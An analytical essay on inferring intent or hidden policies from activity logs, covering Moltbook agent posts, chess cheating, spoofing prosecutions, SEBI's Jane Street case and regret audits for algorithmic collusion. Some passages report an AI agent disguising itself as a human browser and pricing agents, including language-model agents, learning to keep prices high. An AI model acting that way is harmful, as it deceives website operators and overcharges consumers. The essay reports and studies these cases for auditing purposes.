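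| Episode | Timing of the first account | Drop in prevalence after the shutdown | Verdict on origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Undecided | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the forum |
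| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. But the timing method could classify only four of the first accounts, and 15.3% of all classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

The drops in prevalence are not much better as evidence of human prompting. Talk of "my human" fell more than talk of three of the episodes that Li attributes to people. Li's explanation for that drop is that the forum's own instructions had suggested the phrase and the shutdown disrupted those suggestions. Other topics could also have declined for reasons unrelated to human prompting.

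The study may not have found the right first accounts. It searched for the earliest post containing certain keywords, and the keywords for consciousness included common words such as "existence". The earliest match discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and may have been unrelated to the posts that later went viral.

People may well have been behind much of the dramatic content. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, found that several viral screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. But agents that run on their owners' laptops might show the same pattern because the laptops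 are on during those hours.

Timing was more useful for linking accounts to each other. Li found four accounts that had posted 131,399 comments between them, about a third of all comments collected up to 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment this close together across 877 posts, so one script or operator probably ran all four. The comments were unusually varied, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator.

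### Chess engines

Chess investigators have a much better basis for detecting a machine from its actions. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has developed a statistical test for players who secretly use a chess program, or *engine*. An engine scores the available moves in each position, and Regan's model then estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each one. This is a form of noisy rationality in which a higher rating means the player chooses high-scoring moves more reliably. The test leaves out opening moves that players may have memorised.

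The investigator compares the player's actual moves with these estimates. Suppose a set of games contains 250 suitable positions, and the model gives the player a 50% chance of matching the engine's first choice in each. The expected number of matches is 125, with a standard deviation of about 8. A player with 150 matches is 3.2 standard deviations above expectation, and about one honest player in 1,300 would score that high by chance. An organisation that screens thousands of players should expect to see such results from honest players now and then, so the probability that this player cheated also depends on the base rate of cheating.

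Detecting engine use in chess works because the board shows almost everything relevant to the choice of move, the player's rating measures how well they normally play, and anyone can run the engine. A Moltbook investigator has no equivalent of the rating or the engine, and does not know what the agent's owner typed.

The test is weaker against someone who cheats only occasionally. If a player makes 30 suitable moves per game and takes the engine's advice on two of them, that adds one match per game on average, so reaching 3.2 standard deviations would take about 75 games.

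The best-known dispute began in September 2022, when the American grandmaster Hans Niemann beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at a tournament in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day. Niemann publicly admitted to cheating in online games at the ages of 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating in person. Carlsen later accused him of cheating more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

In October 2022 the website Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, the latest of them in 2020. Besides analyzing moves, the site could see when a player switched to another window during a game, and it said that Niemann had confessed privately. The report found no direct evidence of cheating in the Carlsen game or any other in-person game. Regan examined Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found no sign of cheating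 either.

In December 2023, the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. FIDE's investigators had found no statistical evidence that Niemann cheated in person. A few engine moves would leave little trace, so that finding cannot rule out help at a handful of critical moments, but it does not support the accusation either.

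### A browser update that exposed an agent

Website operators face a version of the Moltbook problem every day, and the names that visitors give are little help. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 414,210 visits to an online marketplace in one October week, all under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error, because the visitors were attackers trying stolen passwords. The figures come from Cequence, which sells tools for detecting such traffic and so has an interest in making the problem look serious.

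The same article describes a real agent disguised as a person. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of traffic appeared on a major phone company's website. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The visitors signed in, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

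The timing of a browser update distinguished the suspicious traffic from the phone company's customers. Customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, as people usually update at different times. The share of suspicious traffic using the new version rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, which suggests that a single operator ran the browsers and updated them together. A large employer that manages its staff's computers could produce a similar jump, but its traffic would be unlikely to appear the day after the agent's launch and grow so quickly. Pogorelec does not explain how Cequence separated this traffic from that of other visitors, which an independent auditor would most need to check.

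The article does not name the agent. Lagonsin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic*, reported that Cequence had found Muse, Meta's personal agent, on the sites of more than half the customers it studied, and that Muse also posed as an ordinary browser. The two accounts may describe the same agent, but the update pattern alone cannot confirm this. Nor does it identify the model or the person behind each visit, since a fleet serving thousands of people would update all at once whatever each of them had asked for.

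## Inferring market manipulation from order logs

Each order reaches an exchange under a registered trader's name, so the exchange rarely has to work out which account placed it. The order log also includes cancellations. Surveillance teams at exchanges and regulators therefore have much better evidence than anyone trying to sort Moltbook's posts. But most rules against manipulation depend on why a trader placed an order, which the log doesn't record.

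### What surveillance teams calculate

Suppose a trader wants to sell 10 futures contracts slightly above the current price. Other traders' waiting orders add up to 200 contracts on each side of the market. The trader places an order to sell 10, then orders to buy 300 just below the current price. Someone takes this apparent demand as a sign that the price will rise, and buys the 10 contracts. A third of a second later, the trader cancels the orders to buy. Traders call this *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

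| Measure | Calculation | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rate | Cancelled volume ÷ ordered volume | 300/310 = 97% |
| Order lifetime | Time from placing an order to cancelling it | 0.33 seconds |
| Imbalance | (buy − sell) ÷ (buy + sell), over all waiting orders | Rises from −0.02 to 0.41 |
| Price impact | Price change after the trader's orders, and how much of it lasts | A small rise that fades |
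| Links across markets | Gain or loss on the trader's related positions when the price moves | None |

None of these measures is enough to identify spoofing. Market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day, cancel most of their orders because they update their prices whenever the market moves. They also cancel quickly and often hold related contracts as hedges. Surveillance teams therefore look for sequences, such as a trader repeatedly canceling large orders just after a small order on the other side trades.

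Even a sequence of orders and cancellations can fit two policies. A spoofer cancels the large buy orders because the small sale has gone through. A genuine buyer wants 300 contracts but withdraws whenever the price ticks up. If the price usually ticks up when the small order trades, both traders cancel at the same moments. They would behave differently if someone sold them 20 of the 300 contracts, because the genuine buyer would normally leave the rest of the order in place, while the spoofer would cancel it at once. But spoofers place their large orders where such fills are rare, so the log may contain few events that distinguish the two policies.

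### Spoofing in court

The US Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 prohibits traders from placing bids and offers that they intend to cancel before execution. Prosecutors must therefore prove what a trader intended when placing the order.

A Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia in 2015. In 2011 he had traded futures with two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 36% of the small orders traded but only 0.08% of the large ones. Coscia maintained that the large orders were genuine because anyone could have accepted them.

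Jeremiah Park, who wrote the software, testified that the large orders were meant to pump the market and were designed to avoid trading. The programs cancelled a large order after a set number of milliseconds, when the small order traded, or when any part of the large order was filled. Someone who wants to buy 300 contracts has little reason to cancel the rest after getting 20. The jury learned the rule itself from Park's testimony, including what the programs did in rare cases. The appeals court cited both this testimony and the difference in fill rates when it upheld the conviction in 2017.

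In April 2018, a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former precious-metals trader at the Swiss bank UBS. Flotron had placed orders by hand, so prosecutors had no program to examine. They relied on trading records and on former colleagues, one of whom described learning to spoof by watching Flotron. The only charge left at trial was conspiracy, because the other charges belonged in a different court district. The jury therefore had to decide whether Flotron had agreed with others to commit fraud, which a log of one trader's orders could hardly show.

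Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding spoofing, although he had not placed any of the suspicious orders. His company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing and whom US authorities linked to the 2010 Flash Crash. One function of the software kept an order at the back of the queue, where it was least likely to trade. Sarao testified for the prosecution but acknowledged that he had never told Thakkar about the plan to spoof. In April 2019 the judge threw out the conspiracy charge, and the jury could not agree on whether Thakkar had aided the spoofing. Prosecutors then dropped the case.

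The failed prosecutions of Flotron and Thakkar are weak evidence that order logs can't prove spoofing, since neither jury's decision depended only on whether a trader meant to cancel. In Thakkar's case, both sides accepted that Sarao had spoofed but disputed what Thakkar, the programmer, knew, which could not be determined from the log of Sarao's orders.

### A manipulation case without spoofing

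In 2013 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued the trading firm DRW and its founder, Donald Wilson, over orders that the firm was apparently willing to have accepted. DRW held interest-rate futures contracts of a type that few people traded, so the exchange used bids from the last 15 minutes of the day to help set the official closing price. During 2011 DRW placed more than a thousand bids in that window. These bids raised the closing price, and each rise earned DRW money on the contracts it already held.

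This would look like manipulation to a surveillance program. The bids arrived at the most useful time, moved the price in the firm's favour and led to no trades. The CFTC argued that DRW had pushed the price above its proper level, which the agency took from the market for ordinary interest-rate swaps.

DRW replied that the contract was worth more than an ordinary swap. Its holder received cash each day that rates rose and could reinvest it at the higher rate. When rates fell, the holder had to pay but could borrow at the lower rate. An ordinary swap did not have this advantage. DRW calculated that its bids were still below the contract's true value, so it would have gained if anyone had accepted them.

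In November 2018, after a trial without a jury, Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW. The CFTC had to prove both that the price was artificial and that DRW had intended to influence it, and he found that it had proved neither. The bids were real offers at prices that DRW had good reason to pay. The order log alone could not have shown that DRW had good reason to pay those prices, because that depended on how much the contract was worth.

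### Jane Street's trades on 17 January 2024

A much larger case in India raises the same problem. Jane Street is an American firm that trades with its own money, largely by algorithm. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the firm of manipulating share indices. A circular from India's National Stock Exchange, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), reproduces the 105-page interim order. The order relies mostly on trading data. It quotes letters between the firm and the authorities, but no code or internal messages about the purpose of the trades.

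SEBI ranked the days from January 2023 to March 2025 by the firm's profit on options tied to Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, and took the top 30. Nineteen of these were expiry days, when a set of options makes its final payments based on the index's closing level. After studying minute-by-minute charts, officials kept 17 days and added one from an earlier review. They found one pattern on 15 of these 18 days and another on the remaining three, then added three days from May 2025 that involved a broader index, Nifty.

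Profit was highest on 17 January 2024, when Bank Nifty opened more than 3% down after disappointing results from HDFC Bank, its largest member. The table gives the firm's trades in *crore* (10 million rupees).

| Time | Bank shares and share futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15–11:47 | Bought ₹4,370 crore | Added ₹32,115 crore of bearish positions |
| 11:49–15:30 | Sold ₹5,372 crore | Closed some positions and let others expire |
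| Result | Lost ₹61.6 crore | Gained ₹735 crore |

The options figure is a *cash equivalent*, the value of shares that would gain or lose as much as the options from a small move in the index. By that measure, the new bearish positions were 7.3 times as large as the morning's purchases. The firm built them by selling *calls*, which pay if the index ends above a set level, the strike, and buying *puts*, which pay if it ends below.

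According to SEBI, the purchases held the index up during the morning, which made calls more expensive and puts cheaper, so the firm could sell calls and buy puts at better prices. In its account, the firm's afternoon sales then pushed the index down, which made those options positions profitable. SEBI also argues that the share trades made no economic sense on their own, and that the firm must have known it would reverse them within hours.

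Such a scheme could have been profitable with only a small effect on prices. If the purchases raised the index by an average of 0.19% (about 90 points on an index near 47,000) while the firm was building its options position, the better options prices would have covered the ₹61.6 crore loss. The firm accounted for 15% to 25% of trading in most of the bank shares that morning, so a rise of that size is plausible.

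SEBI's choice of days makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Bearish options earn most when the index falls, so a list of the most profitable days will mostly contain days when the index moved in the firm's favor, whether or not the firm caused the move. Any shares bought as a hedge will tend to lose money on those days. SEBI treats the combination of options profits and share losses as suspicious, but that combination is partly a result of how it chose the days. SEBI says that profit alone is no sign of illegality and that its findings rest on trading patterns, but officials also used those patterns to choose the days. Every expiry day on which the firm traded this way, including those when it lost money, would be a more informative sample.

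### The last-traded-price measure

To show that the purchases pushed prices up, SEBI compared the price of each trade with the price of the trade just before it. If the last trade was at ₹100.00 and the firm then bought at ₹100.05, SEBI credited the firm with +₹0.05. It added up these credits for all the firm's trades in a share, then subtracted the total from the share's price change and assigned the remainder to everyone else.

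ICICI Bank's share price fell ₹6.45 during the morning purchases, from ₹994.20 to ₹987.75. SEBI attributes +₹1,652.85 of that change to the firm and −₹1,659.30 to the rest of the market. Taken literally, this would mean that without the firm's purchases, a share worth ₹994 would have fallen by ₹1,659. For the whole index, SEBI attributes +49,048 points to the firm, although the index stayed below 47,300 all day.

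The totals are so large because the measure counts temporary price changes again and again. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is ₹100.00 and the best offer to sell is ₹100.05. An impatient buyer pays ₹100.05, then an impatient seller accepts ₹100.00. After 1,000 such rounds, the price is back where it began, but the measure attributes +₹50 to the buyer and −₹50 to the seller. The firm's total in ICICI Bank comes from 34,673 trades and averages less than ₹0.05 per trade. SEBI calculated the remainder by subtraction, so it isn't separate evidence that other traders were pushing the price down.

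The underlying counts are more useful. The firm bought ICICI Bank above the last price 7,512 times and below it 1,705 times. In the afternoon it sold below the last price 8,333 times and above it 812 times. It was clearly willing to pay for speed both when buying and when selling, as either a manipulator or a trader hurrying to hedge would be.

A better test would measure how much of each price change remained several minutes later, and compare it with the effect of similarly urgent orders from other firms. Jane Street's defence relies on an equally weak comparison. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm's lawyer argued that the shares in the index rose when Jane Street sold. That doesn't show that the sales had no effect, because prices might have risen further without them. Similarly, ICICI Bank's shares might have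 fallen further without the morning purchases.

Price impact may be easier to establish in shares that trade less. *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes a newer case in which SEBI accused two related companies of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid shares and profit on options.

### The arbitrage explanation

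Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that the share trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", which means reducing its exposure to moves in the index. In July 2025 it told its staff that SEBI had mistaken basic index arbitrage for manipulation. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling an equivalent where it is expensive.

Options prices imply a level for the index. Selling a call and buying a put with the same strike has the same effect as agreeing to sell the index at that strike when the options expire. Traders call this *put–call parity*, and it gives

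implied index level = strike + call price − put price

If the implied level is above the actual index, a trader can sell the index through options, buy the shares and keep the difference. The prices in SEBI's own order make it possible to check whether there was such a gap on 17 January. These figures use the options with a strike of 47,000:

| End of minute | Actual index | Level implied by options | Gap |
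|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 9:19 | 47,107 | 47,209 | 102 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

This supports the firm's account. By the end of the first minute, option prices implied an index 521 points above its actual level. An arbitrageur would respond by selling calls, buying puts and buying shares, which is what Jane Street did. The gap then closed, as it should when arbitrageurs trade. The last prices in a fast opening minute may come from slightly different moments, but options with strikes of 46,800 and 47,200 imply almost the same level.

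The table also casts doubt on SEBI's claim that options traders were following an index that the firm had inflated. Between 9:15 and 9:17, the index rose by 200 points while the level implied by options fell by 226. Other traders also helped start the rise. By SEBI's measure, their trades raised HDFC Bank's share price by ₹16.60 in the first minute, while the firm's trades raised it by ₹1.15.

The firm's choice of options is also consistent with arbitrage. In the first eight minutes, across strikes from 47,000 to 47,400, it sold calls on about 1.88 million units of the index, net of purchases, and bought puts on about 1.77 million. Selling calls and buying puts in nearly equal amounts is effectively a sale of the index. A trader who only wanted to bet on a fall could have done the same, but would not have needed to match the calls and puts so closely.

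Arbitrage can explain the afternoon sales too. The options expired that day, so any shares held against them would have been an unhedged risk by the evening. The loss on shares would then be one side of a combined trade. SEBI said the share trades made no sense on their own, but a hedge only has to make sense together with the position it offsets.

The explanation fits the size of the trades much less well. A full hedge would have needed about ₹32,115 crore of shares, but the firm bought only ₹4,370 crore. The firm could reply that it hedged as much as it could, because index options had 353 times the turnover of the shares that day. Even so, most of its position was a bet on a falling index. If it had sold the whole ₹32,115 crore through options at the widest gap in the table, it would have earned about ₹357 crore from the gap, less than half of the ₹735 crore it made on options.

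The firm also left most of HDFC Bank, the index's largest member, out of the hedge. The bank made up only 7% of the firm's morning purchases, and in the afternoon the firm sold ₹963 crore more of the stock than it had bought. An arbitrageur normally buys the shares in roughly the same proportions as the index. Buying so little HDFC Bank looks less like arbitrage than like a bet that the stock would keep falling after the bank's poor results, though such a bet would be legal.

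### What each account predicts

| Observation on 17 January | If manipulation | If arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Bought shares while selling the index through options | Expected | Expected |
| Often paid more than the last price | Expected | Expected if gaps close quickly |
| Lost on shares and gained on options | Expected | Expected when the index falls |
| Traded five times as much as the day before | Expected | Expected on an expiry day |
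| Options implied a much higher index at 9:15 | Not required | Expected |
| Sold calls and bought puts in similar amounts | Possible | Expected |
| Options position 7.3 times the share purchases | Expected | Not expected |
| Bought little HDFC Bank | Possible | Not expected |

Four of these observations fit both accounts, including the losses on shares, which SEBI considers especially suspicious. The others suggest that the firm was doing some arbitrage and also betting heavily on a fall. They don't show whether it bought any of the shares in order to raise the index, which is the central question. A firm could begin with a genuine arbitrage trade and continue buying because the purchases helped its bet.

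Options prices from later in the morning would help distinguish between the two accounts. The order's table stops at 9:22, when the gap was down to 10 points, but the firm kept buying shares until 11:47. If new gaps kept appearing and the firm's purchases followed them, that would greatly strengthen the arbitrage account, while equally heavy buying without a gap would greatly strengthen SEBI's.

SEBI calls the pattern on the three other Bank Nifty days "extended marking the close", which means pushing the index in the final hour to benefit options about to expire. On 10 July 2024 the firm sold about ₹2,800 crore of shares and futures in the last hour while its bearish options position grew from ₹27,225 crore to ₹44,154 crore. On 15 May 2025 it bought futures while its options position became strongly bullish. On both days the share and futures trades were in the same direction as the new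 options, so they were not hedges.

A possible innocent explanation is that the firm was closing older hedges before its options expired. The final level of the index depends on average prices over the last half hour, so that is a natural time to close them. The firm's share and futures holdings at the start of the hour would show whether its trades closed an existing position or opened a new one.

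SEBI's own table doesn't support its claim that Bank Nifty fell sharply in the final 45 to 60 minutes of 10 July. Bank Nifty futures were at 52,283 at 14:30 and 52,312 just before the close. The firm may have stopped the index from rising, but to show that, SEBI would need to estimate where the index would otherwise have gone.

In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, the exchange wrote to the firm telling it to avoid large options positions and this pattern of trading. SEBI regards the firm's trades in May as defiance of that warning. The letter shows that the firm knew the authorities objected, but a firm that believed it was doing lawful arbitrage might also have continued.

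### Earlier reviews and the dispute over records

Jane Street told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that two earlier reviews had cleared it, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026). NSE conducted one in November 2024, and SEBI's own surveillance department conducted the other in December. Jane Street said both covered January 2023 to April 2024. Twelve of SEBI's 21 dates fall within that period, including 17 January 2024.

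In its order, SEBI mentions the NSE report without describing its findings. It says that in December 2024 it noticed unusual volatility on expiry days and set up a team to examine it in more detail. If the firm has described the earlier reviews accurately, officials with access to much the same trading records reached different conclusions. The newer team may have found what the others missed because it looked at shares and options together, but comparing the methods would require the earlier reports.

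The current appeal is about access to such records. According to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), the firm wants order logs with times, prices, quantities and the names of its *counterparties*, the traders on the other side of its trades. SEBI says it has already supplied everything it relied on at this stage. It removed the counterparties' names as irrelevant because it doesn't accuse the firm of colluding with them. It also says the investigation is still under way.

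The counterparties' names could matter even without collusion. SEBI claims that Jane Street enticed small investors to trade options at misleading prices. More than 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options on 17 January, but SEBI's claim would be weaker if most of Jane Street's counterparties were professional firms with the same price data. SEBI cites a Supreme Court ruling that it need not prove inducement separately once it has proved manipulation, so the names might not decide the case. The full order log would be more useful because the firm's experts could use it to replace the last-traded-price totals with a better estimate of price impact.

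On 7 October 2026 the tribunal asked SEBI to specify what it had shared beyond its legal duty, as reported in Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). It heard the remaining arguments and reserved its order on 21 October, without saying when it would rule. The ruling will settle which records Jane Street can see, not whether the firm manipulated the index. SEBI lifted its trading ban after the firm deposited ₹4,843 crore, the amount of the alleged gains, but as of early October the firm had not resumed trading in India.

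### A detector tested on alleged dates

Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, built a detector that uses public price data, without data on who traded, and tested it using SEBI's dates. One of its inputs is how quickly an option's *delta* changes from minute to minute. Delta is how much the option's price moves when the index moves by one point.

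Chen and Hybinette's main model is an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary data and makes larger errors on unusual data. They trained it on data from 2022, set its alarm thresholds using 2023 and tested it on 209 trading days in 2024. It flagged 41 days, including all ten of SEBI's dates in that period. If the other 31 alerts were all false, its *precision*, the share of alerts that were correct, was 24.4%.

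A much simpler rule, flagging every weekly expiry, might have done equally well. All ten dates were expiry days, and Bank Nifty options expired weekly for most of 2024. Since 209 trading days make up about 42 weeks, the rule would have produced about 42 alerts, caught all ten dates and had a precision of about 24%. The seven models compared did not include this rule. Chen and Hybinette also compared the ten dates with ten other days that had similar volatility and the same time to expiry, and found that delta still behaved differently. But they chose the comparison days from those the detector had not flagged, which made a difference likely.

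The larger problem is that these dates come from an interim order, which SEBI issued before hearing the firm's defence and which the firm disputes. They are therefore not *ground truth*, meaning labels known to be correct. If the firm's explanation is right, the detector found ten days of legal trading. Chen and Hybinette call the 24.4% precision a floor, because some of the 31 other alerts may be manipulation that SEBI missed. But it is a floor only if SEBI is right about the ten dates. If SEBI is wrong about all of them, the true precision could be zero.

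The unlisted days are uncertain as well. SEBI looked closely only at the most profitable days, so a less profitable day with the same pattern would count as normal. Its examination did not cover 2022. If the firm traded the same way that year, the network learned to treat the pattern as normal.

Chen and Hybinette find that the unconfirmed alerts closely resemble SEBI's dates in how much each input contributed, with an average similarity of 0.99 out of 1. They suggest that SEBI's list may be incomplete. But the detector has only three inputs, and they acknowledge that any extreme day might produce the same mix. Two of the highest-scoring unconfirmed alerts fell on 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's election results were moving the market.

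They also tested the idea on US shares, again using a regulator's allegations as labels. The dates came from a lawsuit that the Securities and Exchange Commission filed in April 2026 against a trader called Harsh Patel. Speed of price movement was almost useless for these shares, but a score for sharp rises followed by quick falls worked much better. For one of the two shares they studied most closely, the score ranked a day listed in the lawsuit above an unlisted one 91% of the time. In a wider test, an autoencoder flagged 30 of 31 alleged cases but also 28 of 49 comparison days.

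## Testing conduct without identifying the policy

An auditor can sometimes test a firm's conduct by asking whether any acceptable policy could have produced the log, without having labelled examples of misconduct or determining which policy the firm followed. There may be infinitely many acceptable policies, but if they all produce logs with a property that is easy to check, the auditor can check for that property instead of listing the policies. If the log lacks it, no acceptable policy produced the log, even if the auditor can only partially identify the policy that did.

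Researchers have built tests of this kind for prices and bids. The tests check whether sellers are giving up profit they could earn today. A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most, given its rivals' prices, while a member of a price-fixing cartel keeps its price high even though it could earn more today by undercutting the others.

### Pricing algorithms that reach high prices

Pricing software may be able to keep prices high without any agreement between firms. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used *Q-learning*, which learns by trial and error how much each action earns. The sellers aimed only to maximise their own profits, yet learned to keep prices above the competitive level. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose substantially in two-firm markets after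 both firms switched to pricing algorithms. Later studies also found high prices among language-model agents. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the reported price increases for learning agents at around 22%, or 7% to 10% when the agents differ from one another.

It is less clear how the software comes to set high prices. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), some algorithms learn strategies like tit-for-tat, while others make a statistical mistake, such as assuming that payoffs follow the same pattern in every round when rivals are also learning. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues concluded that the simulations of Calvano's algorithm were not enough to show that it systematically learns to collude. An auditor who measures forgone profit does not need to settle this question, because a seller using either kind of algorithm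 may be passing up a more profitable price.

### Regret and calibrated regret

*Regret* is the profit a seller lost by not having used another price. The simplest version compares what the seller earned with what the best single price would have earned over the whole period. *Calibrated regret* is stricter. The auditor takes all the rounds in which the seller charged $10, asks whether some other price would have earned more in those rounds, then does the same for every other price the seller used and adds up the losses. In symbols, over T rounds,

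calibrated regret = max_σ (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, c is the unit cost, and xₜ(p) is how much the seller would have sold in that round at price p, with rivals' prices unchanged. The rule σ replaces each price with another or keeps it.

Hartline and colleagues use an example to show why the stricter version matters. Two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but both sellers charge 0.66. The first seller can also recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and offers them a price of 0.30 instead. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, and no single price would earn it more than 0.177, so it has no regret by the simple measure. But it would earn another 0.013 if it cut its higher price to 0.60 and left the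 lower one alone, and calibrated regret includes that loss.

It also allows for innocent coordination. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, and each hotel can still be charging its best weekday price.

### Estimating regret from a log

The auditor can see from a log what the seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at another price. Suppose a seller's software sets the price at $10 with probability 0.9 and at $8 with probability 0.1, and one customer arrives in each of 1,000 rounds.

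| Price | Rounds | Sales | Estimated sales if used in every round | Profit if a unit costs $4 | Profit if a unit costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 100 | 50 | 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $10 | 900 | 270 | 270 ÷ 0.9 = 300 | $1,800 | $1,500 |

Because the software chose at random, the $8 rounds are a fair sample of all rounds. A sale at $8 had a one-in-ten chance of being logged, so the auditor counts it as ten sales. If a unit costs $4, the seller earned an average of $1.80 per round at $10 and could have earned $2.00 at $8. It therefore gave up 20 cents per round in 900 rounds and nothing in the other 100, so its calibrated regret is 18 cents per round.

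If the software had always charged $10, the log would contain no information about sales at $8. The 2024 audit therefore requires the seller to give every permitted price some chance in every round. Hartline and colleagues show that software that doesn't do this can be adapted to ignore its own calculation in a small share of rounds and pick a price at random. If the best price is $8, for example, tossing a coin between $8 and $10 in 2% of rounds would cost the seller only about a fifth of a cent per round.

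The auditor sets a target regret r, adds a margin of error to the estimate, and passes the seller if the total is no more than 2r. Let k be the number of prices, P the highest price, q the smallest probability that the software gives any price, and α the acceptable chance of a wrong result. A sufficient number of rounds is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (kP/r)² · (1/q + 1)²

In the example, with a target of five cents and a 5% chance of error, the formula requires almost 200 million rounds. After only 1,000 rounds, the margin of error is $22 per round, more than twice the highest price, so any seller would fail. If the auditor knew that demand was stable, simple averages would bring the margin down to five cents after about 60,000 rounds. The formula requires many more rounds partly because it holds however demand changes from round to round. In their later paper, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge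 that the requirement is large and suggest the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.

The auditor may not know the seller's cost either. The audit requires only a range of plausible costs, and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. In the table, a cost of $5 makes both prices equally profitable and reduces the regret to zero. A seller whose real cost is $4 would therefore pass, given enough data, if the auditor's range included $5.

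### The 2025 refinement

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a seller try every price. Sellers have ordinary reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring $2.99 to $3.00. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales compatible with the data. Raising a price does not increase sales, so sales at an untried price can be at most those at the nearest lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. The regret calculated from these assumed sales is called the *pessimistic calibrated regret*.

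Suppose the seller in the table could also have charged $9 but never did. The auditor assumes 500 sales at $9, the same as at $8. If a unit costs $4, those sales would earn a profit of $2,500. This raises the estimated regret from 18 to 68 cents per round, so the seller would be wise to try $9 occasionally. It can safely ignore a price of $5, because even 1,000 sales at $5 would earn only $1,000. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient about untried prices and still reliably fail sellers with high regret.

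Hartline and colleagues also give a stronger reason to reject the simple regret measure. Many common learning algorithms choose mostly among the prices with the best total profit so far. They construct a market in which a rival can exploit this to lead such an algorithm to charge more than the competitive price for a fixed share of all rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, yet neither has inside information, and neither has any simple regret in the long run. Testing both sellers for calibrated regret would detect this, because prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers' calibrated regret falls to zero. If the auditor tests only one seller, that seller could still pass while a rival steers it towards high prices.

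The audit assesses one run of the software. Suppose a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and ends up running the competitive one. The seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin toss. Hartline and colleagues defend this on the technical ground that no test of observable data could detect the program that did not run. An auditor would need more than a pass to predict how the agent will behave next month.

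A simulation in the same paper shows how much the result depends on the assumed cost. Two Q-learning sellers with the same costs as before, 0.10 and 0.20, played a million rounds, and in most of the 100 repetitions they settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, twice the example threshold of 0.006, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. Its prices looked like those of a competitive seller with higher costs, even though the software used the true cost and wasn't programmed to act as if it were higher. The comparison with the threshold also leaves out the audit's margin of error. With 19 prices and random choices in only 1% of rounds, that margin would still be far too wide after a million rounds for any seller to pass.

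### Bids that no competitor would make

*Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to bids for public works in Japan. It covers about 7,100 municipal auctions and 78,000 national ones, in which firms submitted sealed bids and the lowest bidder generally won. For each bid, the researchers calculated the gap between it and the lowest rival bid. Very small gaps were strangely rare in both sets of data, meaning that few bids won or lost narrowly.

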